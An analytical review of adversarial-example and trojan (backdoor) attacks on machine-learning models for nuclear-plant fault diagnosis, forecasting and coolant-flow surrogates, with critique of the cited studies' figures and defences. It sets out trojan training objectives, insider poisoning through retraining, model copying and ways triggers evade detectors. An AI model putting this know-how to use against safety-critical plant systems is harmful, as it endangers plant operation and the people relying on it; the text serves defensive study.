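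Some protection carried over to attacks the models hadn't trained on. The model trained on one-step examples did almost as well against the repeated attack as the model trained on that attack. Less protection carried over the other way. Against the one-step attack, the model trained on the repeated attack scored 64.58 percent, compared with 74.02 percent for the model trained on one-step examples. This is surprising, since training against a stronger attack ought to help against a weaker one.

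The way the team made its training examples may explain this. In its full form, adversarial training solves a problem that Chae, Kim and Koo (2024), in *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, write as follows:

min over θ of E[max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here θ is the model's weights, y is the correct label, δ is the change to the input, and E is the average over the training data. The worst δ depends on the current weights, so the software has to search for it again as the model learns. The Idaho team seems to have generated one altered example for each clean one and then trained on that fixed set. Its models learned to resist changes that worked on the old weights, but the attacker then computed new changes for the new weights. The table may therefore understate how much adversarial training can help.

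It may also understate the attack's strength, because the default settings printed with the repeated attack let a signal move only 0.05 in total from its random starting point, so many signals would stop short of the limit. A more persistent attacker could probably lower accuracy further.

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but plant operators would care most about transients labelled as normal operation. The team doesn't break these results down by type of error. It reports that another variant, which carries part of each step over into the next, could generally make the classifier label a transient as steady state or the reverse, but it gives no count.

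### A separate detector

Spirito, Kerby and colleagues also trained a second neural network to decide whether an input had been altered. It was right 93.28 percent of the time, but they don't state whether they tested it on reactor data or images. Two other designs reached 86.62 and 62.11 percent at best.

Even with 93 percent accuracy, the detector could raise many false alarms in a plant, where almost every input is genuine. If its errors fell equally on clean and altered inputs, it would wrongly flag 6.7 percent of genuine readings, or about 240 an hour at one reading per second. Requiring several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, unless the same plant condition kept causing the error. An attacker who knows about the detector can also include it in the gradient calculation and look for changes that fool both networks. The team doesn't report testing this attack.

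### How an outsider gets the gradients

An attacker who can't read the model's weights can train a copy on the model's outputs, then use the copy's gradients to find signal changes that fool it. These changes often fool the original too, because both models have learned similar boundaries between classes.

In the programme's 2022 report, Spirito, Gomez and colleagues describe several trials of copying models on reactor data. They used automatic tuning, so the attacker needed little expertise. One target identified reactor events by a vote of many randomised decision trees. The copies, trained on half of a set of 55,000 outputs, matched it at least 98 percent of the time. They also made near-perfect copies of two simpler models that distinguish steady state from transients. One of these, a linear classifier, could be copied well from only 625 points. The simpler runs took five minutes at most.

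The neural networks that the team copied in 2022 were easy targets because they had learned handwritten digits and artificial sine waves, not reactor behaviour. The digit copy reached 96 percent, while the sine-wave copies were mediocre at forecasting several points ahead. Copying a model also doesn't automatically give an attacker gradients. Many of the 2022 copies were tree-based, and a decision tree's output changes in jumps, so the loss has no useful slope to follow. An attacker facing such a model would have to train a neural network on its outputs.

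The 2023 work includes a small test of whether altered reactor data can fool a model that has no gradients. The team altered twelve samples to produce chosen wrong labels and gave them to a classifier that labels each point by its most similar training examples. The text reports seven errors, two of which matched the intended label, but the table shows six errors and one match. In three of the six, the classifier mistook a trip of all the coolant pumps for a trip of one. It classified none of the twelve samples as normal operation. This result suggests that an attacker without the model's own gradients can cause errors but has little control over which ones.

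To copy the model, an attacker also needs examples of faults. The simulator supplied thousands of examples of each event, whereas a real plant's records consist almost entirely of normal operation. A copy trained on those records would learn little about where the model separates one fault from another. An attacker could generate fault data on another simulator, but would then need the plant's model to classify it. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues conclude that protecting the data is a better defence than choosing a more complicated model. This protection should extend to the model's stored answers, since an attacker with an archive of inputs and diagnoses would not need to query the model.

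Explaining a model's outputs can reveal more about the model than the outputs alone. Kim, Kim and Euom (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Function Extraction Attacks*, built an anomaly detector for an industrial testbed with turbine, boiler and water-treatment processes. It read 87 variables and reported every second whether conditions were normal. Another program explained each result by varying the input slightly, recording the output and fitting a linear model to the responses. The linear model's coefficients show which way each signal pushes the result, so they give a rough estimate of the detector's gradient.

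In Kim and colleagues' study, the attacker has already broken into the internal network. The attacker alters the data going to the detector, collects its outputs and explanations, and trains a copy on them. Kim and colleagues tested copies of several designs on 284,400 data points and found no large difference between them. They don't compare copies made with and without the explanations, so the experiment can't show how much the explanations helped. The attack would also be easy to notice, because the operators' screens would display the effects of each altered input. A plant could reduce the exposure by showing explanations only on operators' screens and keeping them out of exported data.

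### Would it work on real instruments?

The Idaho attack altered all 27 inputs at once. In a plant, those signals may come through different cabinets and networks, and an attacker who controlled only some of the signals would have much less effect, as in the three-signal example. One of the 27 variables is the age of the reactor core, which barely changes from day to day, so even a small jump would look wrong. The attack is most plausible where all the data pass through one point, such as a gateway or a database, before reaching the model. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* studies attackers with much narrower access.

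The limit of 0.05 allows fairly large changes to the signals. The attack keeps altered values between 0 and 1, which indicates that the team scaled each variable by its range in the data. These ranges are wide because the data include accidents. If a pressure signal ran from 5 to 16 megapascals, a change of 0.05 would be 0.55 megapascals. Industrial pressure transmitters are usually accurate to within 1 percent of their range, so the change would be several times the normal instrument error. Nuclear plants also measure important quantities with several independent sensors, so a shift that large in one sensor would stand out from the others.

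A more informative test would measure accuracy at limits of 1 percent or less, but Spirito, Kerby and colleagues report no such figures for their reactor classifier. In the three-signal example, a limit of 0.01 could move the score by at most 0.12, so the attack would succeed only when the plant was close to the boundary between two labels. A real classifier with more inputs and a curved boundary could be easier or harder to fool than this example.

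Physics also constrains the attacker. The heat that coolant carries out of a core is roughly proportional to its flow times its temperature rise. If all the readings are near the top of their ranges, raising the reported flow and temperature rise by 5 percent each and lowering the reported power by 5 percent throws the heat balance off by about 16 percent, which a simple residual check would catch. These methods come from attacks on images, which face no such check because slightly changing a photograph's pixels breaks no physical law.

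The same problem arises in power systems. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), attack methods taken straight from image recognition are not effective there, because the altered data must also obey the physical laws governing the grid. The report adds that researchers have since designed attacks that get past the grid's checks for bad data. Someone attacking a reactor could likewise search only among changes that keep the heat balance intact. This would leave fewer possible changes and probably reduce the classifier's accuracy less, but the Idaho experiment doesn't test it.

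The attack is harder still because operators and many models follow trends, whereas the experiment altered data points one by one. The attacker would have to keep the false readings consistent from one second to the next as the plant changed.

### Defences since 2023

There is little evidence that defences for power-plant models have improved since the Idaho experiment. The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute has been developing an operator-support system since 2022 that diagnoses abnormal events, predicts how they will develop and recommends actions. Chae and colleagues set out to study attacks on its diagnosis module because they worry that a wrong diagnosis with high confidence could cause operators to make mistakes. They expect an attacker to keep the signal changes small to avoid suspicion.

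They exclude attacks that need full access to the model as highly unlikely for nuclear software. Instead, they consider an attacker who sees only the model's answers and looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong one:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The model is f, and d measures the distance between the genuine and altered inputs. The attacker starts with a large change that alters the diagnosis and shrinks it step by step, checking each time that the diagnosis is still wrong. This requires many queries but no gradients. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) also describes attacks without gradients, on models of coolant flow. It is reasonable to assume that an outsider lacks full access to the model, but this leaves out the insider whom Spirito and Lamb assumed. A good copy of the model would also give an outsider much of the insider's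 advantage.

The planned defences are adversarial training and two methods that need less computation. Mix-up trains the model on blends of two examples, with their labels blended in the same proportions. Label smoothing shifts a little of the correct class's weight to the other classes. With twelve classes and a smoothing factor of 0.1, the correct class would count as about 0.91 instead of 1. Neither method searches for the worst change an attacker could make, so there's less reason to expect them to withstand a repeated attack. Chae and colleagues report no accuracy figures for any attack or defence, although they write in their conclusion that the study highlighted the feasibility of misdiagnosis.

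They do report a pilot analysis of which variables the diagnosis depends on. In one simulated accident, the model's attention had a single sharp peak. This kind of analysis could help defenders decide which signals need extra protection, but it could also show attackers which ones to alter.

The design of the Korean system may matter more than these training methods. A separate module checks incoming signals before they reach the diagnosis module and tries to reconstruct any that look unlike its training data. A gradient attack would also have to get past this check. The reconstruction might undo some of the attack's changes, but it could also distort a genuine transient that is unfamiliar. *Deep Autoencoding Gaussian Mixture Model for Detection of Manipulation Attacks* (Bae, Shin and Lee, 2024) presents a detector for falsified plant data, for which few real training examples exist.

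Results from other industries are mixed too. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) compares attacks and defences on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test simulation of a chemical plant. The fault-diagnosis models were highly vulnerable, and some defences worked better than others. The study proposes combining adversarial training with quantization, which rounds each input to coarse steps so that many small changes disappear. Rounding suits a reactor's slowly changing signals reasonably well, but steps coarse enough to remove a 5 percent change would also hide the early signs of a real fault. Tusher, Rahman and colleagues also propose adversarial training to protect models that predict when wind turbines need maintenance.

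*Resilient Machine Learning*, a 2024 survey of the nuclear field by Khadka, Sthapit and colleagues, calls for testing both the model and its data against attack. But developers still mainly train operator-support models on simulated faults, as Shin, Kim and Koo noted in 2026 in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Nuclear Power Plant Fault Diagnosis Using Adversarial Debiasing*. Engineers would need to know how such a model normally performs on real sensor data before they could recognise an attack from a drop in accuracy.

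## A trojan planted in a classifier of reactor states

The adversarial examples in the Idaho experiments fooled a model that nobody had tampered with, but the attacker had to compute new changes for each set of readings. With a trojan, the attacker alters the model in advance so that a fixed pattern in the readings is enough to produce the answer the attacker chose.

A team at Idaho State University planted trojans in neural networks that classify the state of two simulated reactors, then tried three defences. McLaren, Mena and colleagues presented the attack in the American Nuclear Society's *Transactions* in June 2023. McLaren returned to it in a 2025 master's thesis, *The Viability of Trojan Attacks on Machine Learning Models and Defense Mechanisms*, using the same simulators and defences. The 2023 report by Spirito, Kerby and colleagues gives the fullest published figures.

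### A second objective in training

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to make its average loss on the training data as small as possible. To plant a trojan, the attacker adds a second term:

minimise E[L(θ, x, y)] + α · E[L(θ, T(x), t)]

The first term is the loss on clean readings, x, with their correct labels, y. In the second, T(x) is a set of readings with the trigger added, t is the label the attacker wants, and α weights the term. A model with a low loss on both terms is accurate on ordinary data and outputs t when the trigger appears. The attacker can get this result by mixing triggered examples, all labelled t, into the training data.

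Engineers normally validate a model by measuring its accuracy on data held back from training. Those data contain no trigger, so the test estimates only the first term. Take the three-signal classifier used earlier to explain adversarial examples, in which a positive score means transient and a negative one means steady state. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ never add up to more than 1.8 in genuine data, and that an attacker adds one more term to the score:

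s = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 5x₃ − 3.2 − 50 · max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1.8)

On genuine data the added term is zero, so the altered classifier gives the same scores as the original. If the attacker sets x₁ and x₂ to 0.95, the term subtracts 5. The rest of the score can't exceed 2.75, so the label is steady state whatever the value of x₃. Many neural networks are built from units that compute this kind of maximum, and they can learn such a term from examples that contain the trigger, without anyone writing it in.

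Random testing is unlikely to find the trigger either. If the trigger required each of 12 signals to fall within a particular tenth of its range, a random set of readings would match it about once in a trillion tries.

In a real network, the hidden behaviour is spread over many weights and can reduce the network's accuracy on clean inputs. When the Idaho State team attacked a classifier of clothing images, accuracy on clean images fell from 82.5 to 72.5 percent, a drop that validation would have caught.

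### How a trojaned model reaches a plant

Spirito, Kerby and colleagues see the main danger in models that a company finds online, because anyone can publish a trojaned copy and wait for others to use it. A supplier's model carries the same risk if someone tampers with it before delivery. According to Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, the attacker needs the parameters of the model or a similar one, but can use similar data from elsewhere instead of the original training data.

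An attacker can also plant a trojan through routine retraining, without modifying the model directly. The 2023 report illustrates this with a fictional employee whose job is to collect data for a model upgrade. He adds examples that contain the trigger and are labelled as transients, although some of them show steady operation. His colleagues retrain the model, find that it is about as accurate as the old one, and install it. About a month later he passes the trigger through the live model, and the operators rush to shut down a healthy reactor.

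Comparing the training labels with the plant's operating log could have exposed the attacker, because it would have shown steady readings labelled as transients.

The attacker still has to get the trigger into the live data, and someone who can do that could also inject false readings or compute adversarial examples. But a trojan is more reliable and lets the attacker choose the wrong label. The repeated adversarial attack on the Idaho classifier made it wrong about two times in three, usually without control over which wrong label it gave, while the trojans described below produced the chosen label almost every time. An attacker might also avoid needing live access by choosing a trigger that the plant sometimes produces by itself, such as an unusual but legitimate operating condition, though the Idaho State experiments don't test this.

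### Results on two simulated plants

The team began with Asherah, the International Atomic Energy Agency's reactor simulator, and a network that only distinguishes steady state from transients. The trigger changed 12 of the 97 variables in the data, in a pattern that traced the outline of a company logo taken from earlier work on images. The pattern had no physical meaning, and the order of the data columns determined which signals it changed.

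At first the attack worked in about 75 percent of trials when the trigger meant "transient" and 50 percent when it meant "steady state". After the team corrected an error in its program, all 18 further trials succeeded. In the 2023 results, a trigger meaning "steady state" raised the share of triggered samples labeled "steady state" from 51 to 100 percent, and accuracy on clean data stayed at 99 percent. A trigger meaning "transient" raised the share labeled "transient" from 50 to 100 percent, and accuracy on clean data rose from 97 to 100 percent.

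Those percentages may come from very few samples. The 2022 test sets contained 100 triggered and 100 clean samples, and even a perfect score on 100 samples is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues also listed testing on outside data as future work, so part of the early success may come from testing on examples the network had already seen.

The harder test used the Generic Pressurized Water Reactor data, which covers normal operation and eleven kinds of transient. The table shows the percentage of clean samples labeled correctly and the percentage of triggered samples given the attacker's label. The mixed set contains both kinds of sample.

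| Attacker's label and test data | Before the attack | After the attack | After retraining on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedwater pump trip, clean | 79.11 | 82.84 | 79.74 |
| Feedwater pump trip, triggered | 3.61 | 98.40 | 6.41 |
| Feedwater pump trip, mixed | 60.62 | 87.12 | 60.61 |
| Normal operation, clean | 81.90 | 83.30 | 81.75 |
| Normal operation, triggered | 88.86 | 99.85 | 88.86 |
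| Normal operation, mixed | 63.56 | 87.40 | 63.54 |

The attack clearly succeeded with the feedwater label. The network almost never gave triggered data that label before the attack, and almost always did afterwards. Accuracy on clean data rose by nearly four percentage points, so plant staff comparing the two versions would have thought the trojaned one was an improvement.

The result for normal operation is harder to interpret. If the printed figures are correct, the original network already labelled 88.86 percent of triggered samples as normal, and the trojan added only 11 percentage points. Most of the effect would then come from the trigger, which the team computed from the original network's weights, rather than from the retraining.

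But the printed figures are inconsistent, because a mixture of clean and triggered samples can't score 63.56 percent if the network scores above 80 percent on both kinds. If 88.86 is a misprint for 8.86, a mixture of three clean samples to one triggered sample would score 63.64 percent before the attack, 87.44 after it and 63.53 after retraining, all within a tenth of a point of the reported scores. The same proportions roughly fit the feedwater results. A misprint therefore seems likely, which would mean the trojan that hides transients was about as strong as the one that produces false ones.

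### A hidden transient and a false alarm

If the plant is running normally, a trigger that makes the classifier report "feedwater pump trip" causes a false alarm. Operators can check the pump and the feedwater flow and see that both are fine. Even if they shut the reactor down first, the mismatch between the diagnosis and the instruments gives them a reason to investigate the model.

A trigger that makes the classifier report "normal operation" gives operators no such reason. They also lose time they could have used to keep the plant away from the limits at which the protection system scrams the reactor.

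Hiding a transient is more harmful than causing a false alarm, but it is also harder to time. An attacker can cause a false alarm on any day, whereas hiding a transient requires the trigger to be in the data while a real one is happening. The attacker would have to wait for a transient, cause one by other means, or leave the trigger in the data for weeks, which would give any input screening many chances to catch it.

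Because the classifier has twelve labels, the attacker can also make it swap one transient's label for another's. Operators who know that something is wrong might then follow the procedure for the wrong fault. Spirito, Gomez and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to provoke a particular response. The swap may be harder to notice than a false alarm, because many instruments really would show abnormal values.

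### Retraining on clean data

The team had planted the trojan by training only the last two layers of the network. To remove it, they trained every layer for ten passes over clean data that the network had not seen, roughly 18,000 samples or 16 percent of the data set. The share of triggered samples labelled as a feedwater pump trip fell from 98.40 to 6.41 percent, close to its original level, and accuracy on clean data also returned to about its original level.

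For the trigger that meant normal operation, the score after retraining matched the score before the attack to four digits. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues write that such matches occurred several times and that they raise concerns that need checking. The team can't simply have tested the original network twice, because the clean and mixed scores differ slightly. The match may have a harmless explanation if the true figure is 8.86 percent. If about one sample in eleven showed normal operation, and both networks classified exactly those samples as normal, both would score exactly that share.

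The team could confirm that the treatment had removed the trojan only because it had the trigger. Without the trigger, nobody at a plant could check whether the treatment had worked. The trojan in the experiment was also confined to two layers, which may have made it easier to remove than one present from the start of training.

The report recommends continual retraining as a defence, but this is sound only if the data has been verified as clean. The Georgia Tech forecaster's predictions became badly inaccurate because it retrained on altered data.

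### Inspecting the final layer

The team next looked for traces of the trojan in the classifier's weights, a defence that requires no knowledge of the trigger. Fields and colleagues had proposed in 2021 that the final-layer weights leading to the attacker's label would be unusually high on average, so a standard outlier test could identify that label. On the reactor data, this method worked only a few times.

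The team then compared whole final layers. In one passage it reports that the trojaned networks have a higher average weight, and in another that they have a lower one. The paper's tables mostly show a lower average. The spread of the weights is a more consistent sign of a trojan. In one pair of reactor networks, the average was −0.061 in the clean network and −0.114 in the trojaned one, while the gap between the lowest and highest weights grew from 0.116 to 0.333. In an Asherah pair, the average didn't change, but the gap grew about sixfold.

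A simple classifier distinguished trojaned networks from clean ones with 84 to 100 percent accuracy. It compared each network with its most similar neighbours, using either the average weight alone or the average and the spread. The scores differ by multiples of four points, which suggests that each run tested only 25 networks. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues call the perfect scores strange and say they need closer examination. All of these networks were convolutional, a type originally designed for images. In early work on a plainer type, the average weights looked the same for clean and trojaned networks, and only the spread differed.

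Another reason to doubt the perfect scores is that the detector may have learned to recognise retraining rather than trojans. The trojaned networks had extra training concentrated on their last two layers, and the report doesn't describe a comparison with clean networks that had the same extra training. The team proposes using the detector to compare a model before and after an upgrade. Every upgrade involves retraining, so a detector that recognises retraining could reject all of them.

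According to the 2022 report, a simpler sign of a trojan is that one label accounts for most of the model's wrong answers. A reactor classifier may show the same sign without a trojan, because it confuses similar faults.

### Screening the inputs

The remaining defence checks the data before they reach the model. The team trained an autoencoder, the same type of network used in the hand-tuned Georgia Tech malfunction detector, on half of the clean reactor data. They then tested it on equal numbers of clean and triggered samples, flagging any sample that the autoencoder reconstructed poorly. They measured each trigger's strength as the mean squared change it made to the data.

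| | Weaker trigger | Stronger trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared change | 0.3554 | 1.1015 |
| Alarm level for the rebuilding error | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Triggered samples caught | 100% | 100% |
| Overall accuracy | 95.64% | 99.99% |

Since the autoencoder caught every triggered sample, all its errors were false alarms. With the weaker trigger, it flagged about 8.7 percent of clean samples. At one reading per second, that would be more than 300 false alarms an hour, and some could come during real transients. Spirito, Kerby and colleagues warn that discarding flagged data could cause operators to miss a transient, and that the autoencoder has to train on every type of event or it will treat any type it hasn't seen as an anomaly.

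The team "eyeballed" the alarm levels from a plot that included the triggered data. A defender would have only clean data to set them from. The choice of level also depends heavily on the trigger. If an autoencoder perfectly rebuilt the clean readings underneath a trigger, its error would equal the trigger's mean squared change. The level of 0.75 would therefore probably miss the weaker trigger, and the level of 0.3 would probably miss one slightly weaker still.

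Both triggers were also large. The adversarial examples in the same programme changed each variable by at most 0.05, a mean squared change of no more than 0.0025. If the two experiments scaled the data in the same way, the typical change from the weaker trigger was about 12 times bigger. The test therefore shows that an autoencoder can catch a conspicuous trigger, but not whether it can catch one designed to evade it.

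### Trojans in models that output numbers

Many digital twins forecast a level or estimate a temperature instead of choosing a label. *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why defences built for classifiers don't carry over to such regression models. A common defence searches for a small input change that would force the model to output each label in turn, and treats a label as suspect if it is unusually easy to force. A classifier with twelve labels needs twelve searches, but a model that outputs a number has infinitely many possible targets.

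Du and colleagues instead search for a small change that makes the model give nearly the same output, whatever it is, for very different inputs. This method clearly outperformed four adapted classifier defences on image models that estimate where a person is looking or how their head is turned. But it relies on the trojan having one fixed target, which a trojan in a forecaster needn't have. *BACKTIME* (2024), the first trojan attack on forecasts of several variables at once, creates the false forecast by adding the attacker's pattern to a recent genuine value. The false forecast therefore differs each time and joins smoothly onto the real data.

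A later attack, *BadTime* (2025), extends the range from 12 time steps ahead to 720. For a forecaster like the Georgia Tech one, which works in quarter-second steps, that would be an increase from three seconds to three minutes. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a delay between the trigger and the false part of the forecast, so an investigator who examined only the readings just before the error might find nothing odd.

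The closest test of physical consequences comes from electricity distribution. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, planted trojans in forecasters of local resources such as solar power, then let scheduling software act on the forecasts in four simulated networks. Their training objective has the same two parts as the one above, but they chose the false forecast for the damage it would do to operations rather than the size of its error. When the scheduler was set to minimise cost, the trigger raised the average cost to 18.5 percent above the best possible, compared with 1.3 percent for an untampered forecaster.

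In one case the forecaster predicted too much solar power, so the batteries didn't charge enough beforehand and the network had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt car charging. When Chen and colleagues removed the option of interrupting car charging, the software couldn't find a workable schedule. The share of voltages outside their limits also rose, but its average stayed below 1 percent in all three kinds of task tested. On clean data, the trojaned forecaster's mean squared error was about 9 percent higher than normal in one network and 15 percent higher in another. An engineer could easily attribute that to ordinary variation between training runs.

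### Do detectors find unfamiliar triggers?

Chen and colleagues also tested their trigger against two anomaly detectors trained on clean data. They measured AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random triggered sample higher than a random clean one. The detectors reached 0.504 and 0.505, where guessing gives 0.5. The same detectors did better against cruder attacks, reaching 0.82 in the best case, and simple physical checks also caught some of those attacks, such as ones that implied solar power at night. Chen and colleagues' triggers were small and stayed within physical limits. The near-chance detection is close to the opposite of the Idaho State result, and the size and shape of the trigger probably explain much of the difference.

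Nguyen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeGuard*, adapted thirteen existing defences to forecasters and found a similar weakness. The best of three detectors that screen live inputs averaged 0.551. The detectors also slowed forecasting by a factor of roughly 4 to 100, which would rule some of them out for a twin that has to keep pace with a plant. The defences that act on training did somewhat better. These are the results for road-traffic data under the *BACKTIME* attack:

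| Defence | Average error on clean data | Average distance from the attacker's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.61 | 14.20 |
| Retraining on clean data | 18.93 | 18.20 |
| Best earlier defence | 18.97 | 22.40 |
| TimeGuard | 18.05 | 39.30 |

A good defence keeps the first number low and the second high. Without a defence, the forecaster's predictions matched the attacker's pattern more closely than they matched real traffic. Retraining on clean data, which seemed to remove the Idaho State trojan almost completely, helped this forecaster only a little.

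Nguyen and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. First, an attacker usually alters only some of the variables, so a defence that evaluates all of them together dilutes the evidence, much as the Georgia Tech malfunction detector did by averaging its error over 70 variables. Second, some classifier defences rely on poisoned examples having an unusual loss early in training, but in forecasting the losses on clean and poisoned examples soon become nearly the same.

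TimeGuard, their own defence, assesses each variable separately. It starts training on a small set of examples that pass two tests. The first checks whether a model can work backwards from the later values to the earlier ones, since a trojan links the trigger to the false forecast in only one direction. The second checks whether an example differs enough from its nearest neighbours, because poisoned examples tend to resemble one another. TimeGuard then gradually admits more examples, up to half of the data. It requires no verified clean data, though training took about 58 percent longer.

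TimeGuard's results vary with the data. On measurements from electrical transformers, it raised the distance from the attacker's forecast only from 0.81 to 1.44, while the error on clean data grew by about 14 percent. Nobody seems to have tried it on reactor data, where transients are rare and may look very similar from one simulated run to the next. The test that flags similar examples as suspect might then discard these transients, which matter most for training a twin.

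The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, discusses overfitting in trojan detectors as a separate topic. An overfitted detector has learned the peculiarities of the models used to develop it and does worse on others. The Idaho State weight classifier may also be overfitted, since one team made all of its clean and trojaned examples in much the same way.

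*Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators* (2026) extends trojans to neural operators, surrogate physics models that compute a whole field, such as the velocity throughout a coolant channel, from conditions at its boundary. A defence that looks for a wrong label or a single fixed output has little evidence to use when the output is an entire flow pattern. To test whether a defence would protect a reactor twin, a developer could give a separate team full knowledge of the defence and have it plant trojans in the twin, with triggers designed to avoid detection. The Idaho State team didn't run that test, so its detection rates are best read as upper limits.

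## Neural-network models of coolant flow misled by a few altered inputs

The surrogate models called neural operators fill in what a coolant channel's few sensors can't measure, predicting the pressure or velocity at every point from conditions at the boundary, such as the speed and temperature of the incoming coolant. (The name comes from mathematics, where an operator turns one function into another. It has nothing to do with the people who run the plant.)

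In March 2026 a team based mainly at the University of Illinois attacked four neural-network models of coolant flow in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*. Altering between one and ten of 102 inputs shifted the predicted fields by as much as 63 percent. One of the four models appears to have a serious weakness. But much of the remaining effect would also occur in a perfect model given a false reading, and that calls for a different defence.

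### How a neural operator works

An ordinary flow simulation divides the channel into thousands of small cells and solves the equations of motion repeatedly until the solution settles. For the Illinois benchmark, this took 45 to 90 minutes per case on a 16-core processor, while the trained neural operators produced a prediction in about 2 milliseconds. But the team first had to run 1,546 simulations to train and test the operators, which would take at least 48 days on one such processor.

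Fast estimates of the whole field could help staff assess how materials are degrading, spot anomalies and plan maintenance, according to *Low-Latency Activation-Regularized Sparse Neural Operators with Distillation Assistance* (2026). MIMONet, one of the four attacked designs, has already been tested in conditions closer to those in a reactor. *Virtual Sensing to Enable Real-Time Monitoring of Inaccessible Locations & Unmeasurable Parameters* (2024) reports errors below 5 percent in trials that included the passages between fuel rods in a pressurised water reactor.

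A common design, DeepONet, splits the work between two networks. The trunk network takes a position, y, and returns a set of numbers, each of which forms a pattern across the channel. The branch network takes the boundary conditions, u, and sets how much of each pattern to use:

field(y) = b₁(u) · t₁(y) + b₂(u) · t₂(y) + … + c

The t terms are the patterns, the b terms are the amounts of each, and c is a constant learned in training. If a false input changes b₁, the prediction changes wherever the first pattern isn't zero, which may be the whole channel. So one bad reading at the inlet can distort the prediction far from the sensor.

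### Four models of a heat exchanger

The benchmark is a rectangular channel with heated walls. Its inputs are the inlet velocity, the inlet temperature and the heat flux (the heat entering through each unit of wall area) at 100 positions. The models predict pressure and three components of velocity at 3,977 points, or 15,908 numbers in all. The team trained four architectures:

- MIMONet encodes the inputs and the position separately, joins the results and passes them to one output network.
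- NOMAD multiplies the encoded inputs and position together before a final network.
- S-DeepONet processes the 100 heat-flux values in sequence with a recurrent network.
- POD-DeepONet uses 32 fixed patterns for each predicted quantity, which the team extracted from the training simulations, so the network only chooses the amounts.

On 310 clean test cases, their average errors were between 1.3 and 1.5 percent.

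The inlet temperature ranges from −10 to 50 °C and the pressure stays close to atmospheric, whereas the coolant in a pressurised water reactor is at about 300 °C and more than 150 times atmospheric pressure. The success rates also cover pressure and velocity, not temperature, so they give little support to the team's warnings about displaced hot spots and false thermal margins.

### A search that needs only the model's answers

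The attacker in this study can submit inputs and see the predicted field, but can't see the model's weights. The attack starts with random candidates, each specifying which inputs to replace and with what values. It keeps the candidates that shift the prediction most, mixes them to make new ones, and repeats. Unlike the attacks on the Idaho fault classifier, it doesn't need gradients. On POD-DeepONet and S-DeepONet, it did much better than a gradient attack.

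Each search took about two minutes and, at the team's settings, could require thousands of trial predictions. An attacker would need a copy of the model or nearly unrestricted access to the live one, and would have to know each input's normal range. The team assumes write access to the sensor data and doesn't demonstrate an intrusion. Two minutes is a long time when plant conditions are changing, so an attacker would probably have to prepare changes in advance for the conditions they expected.

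The search kept every replacement value within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data. Each value therefore looked ordinary on its own, but it could still be far from the value it replaced. For example, an inlet temperature of 50 °C could become 2 °C, which would be obvious to anyone watching the trend.

### How far the predictions moved

The team measured the effect of an attack as

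E = ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖

Here f(x) is the field predicted from genuine inputs, f(x′) is the field predicted from altered ones, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all points. The team calls E an error. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the search raised E above a given level.

| Inputs altered, and level passed | MIMONet | NOMAD | S-DeepONet | POD-DeepONet |
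|---|---|---|---|---|
| One input, 10% | 100 | 87.0 | 100 | 100 |
| One input, 20% | 55.8 | 54.2 | 51.9 | 71.3 |
| One input, 30% | 9.4 | 8.6 | 17.1 | 24.5 |
| One input, 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three inputs, 30% | 13.1 | 22.6 | 94.5 | 25.2 |
| Three inputs, 40% | 0 | 0 | 77.7 | 0 |
| Ten inputs, 30% | 36.1 | 62.3 | 100 | 29.6 |
| Ten inputs, 40% | 0 | 17.1 | 99.0 | 0 |

Random changes within the same limits passed the 30 percent level in at most 0.6 percent of cases with one altered input, 1.9 percent with three and 8.7 percent with ten. The search did better than chance, but this comparison overstates its advantage, because for every model except S-DeepONet, all the successful one-input attacks altered one of the two inlet conditions, while a random pick from 102 inputs nearly always lands on a heat-flux value. Ten random changes still shifted the prediction by 18 to 23 percent on average.

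The abstract links changes to "fewer than 1% of inputs" with errors of 37 to 63 percent. With 102 inputs, only a one-input change is under 1 percent, and altering three changes nearly 3 percent. The error range comes from the largest shift for each model across all its attacks, including those that altered ten inputs. No one-input attack exceeded 40 percent, so errors in most of that range required altering at least three inputs.

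The claim that the attacks are undetectable has the same problem. The team checked whether each altered prediction stayed within three standard deviations of the clean predictions. Every successful one-input attack passed this test. With three or more altered inputs, at most 28.2 percent of successful attacks passed. None passed for S-DeepONet, so the test caught every successful attack that caused the largest shifts.

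It's not surprising that the one-input attacks passed the test, because the model's predictions matched a somewhat slower inlet flow, which is normal. The test uses no information about actual conditions in the channel, unlike stronger detectors, which compare signals with one another.

The altered heat-flux values should be easier to catch than the team suggests. In the benchmark, the heat flux always follows a smooth half-wave along the channel, and only its height varies, so replacing one value leaves a spike. Near the ends, where the true flux is almost zero, the smallest replacement the search allowed was about 6.3 kilowatts per square metre. The team argues that its altered inputs would also pass standard tests on all the inputs together, but it calculated this as if the 100 values varied independently. Real heat-flux profiles are less regular, so a check for such spikes would have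 to be looser in a plant, but would still be worthwhile.

These shifts are also hard to compare with the clean error of about 1.5 percent, because the team almost certainly computed the shifts on outputs rescaled to run from −1 to 1 but reports the clean errors on unscaled ones. Successful attacks moved pressure by 51 to 73 percent on average, yet all the pressures in the training data lie between 98,450 and 102,380 pascals, so a jump across the entire range would be only 4 percent of the actual pressure. The models' mean squared error in validation was 0.012 to 0.014. If that figure refers to the rescaled outputs, the clean error on that scale was at least 11 percent, and the worst attacks made the predictions three to six times worse at most, compared with the 25 to 42 times that the team reports.

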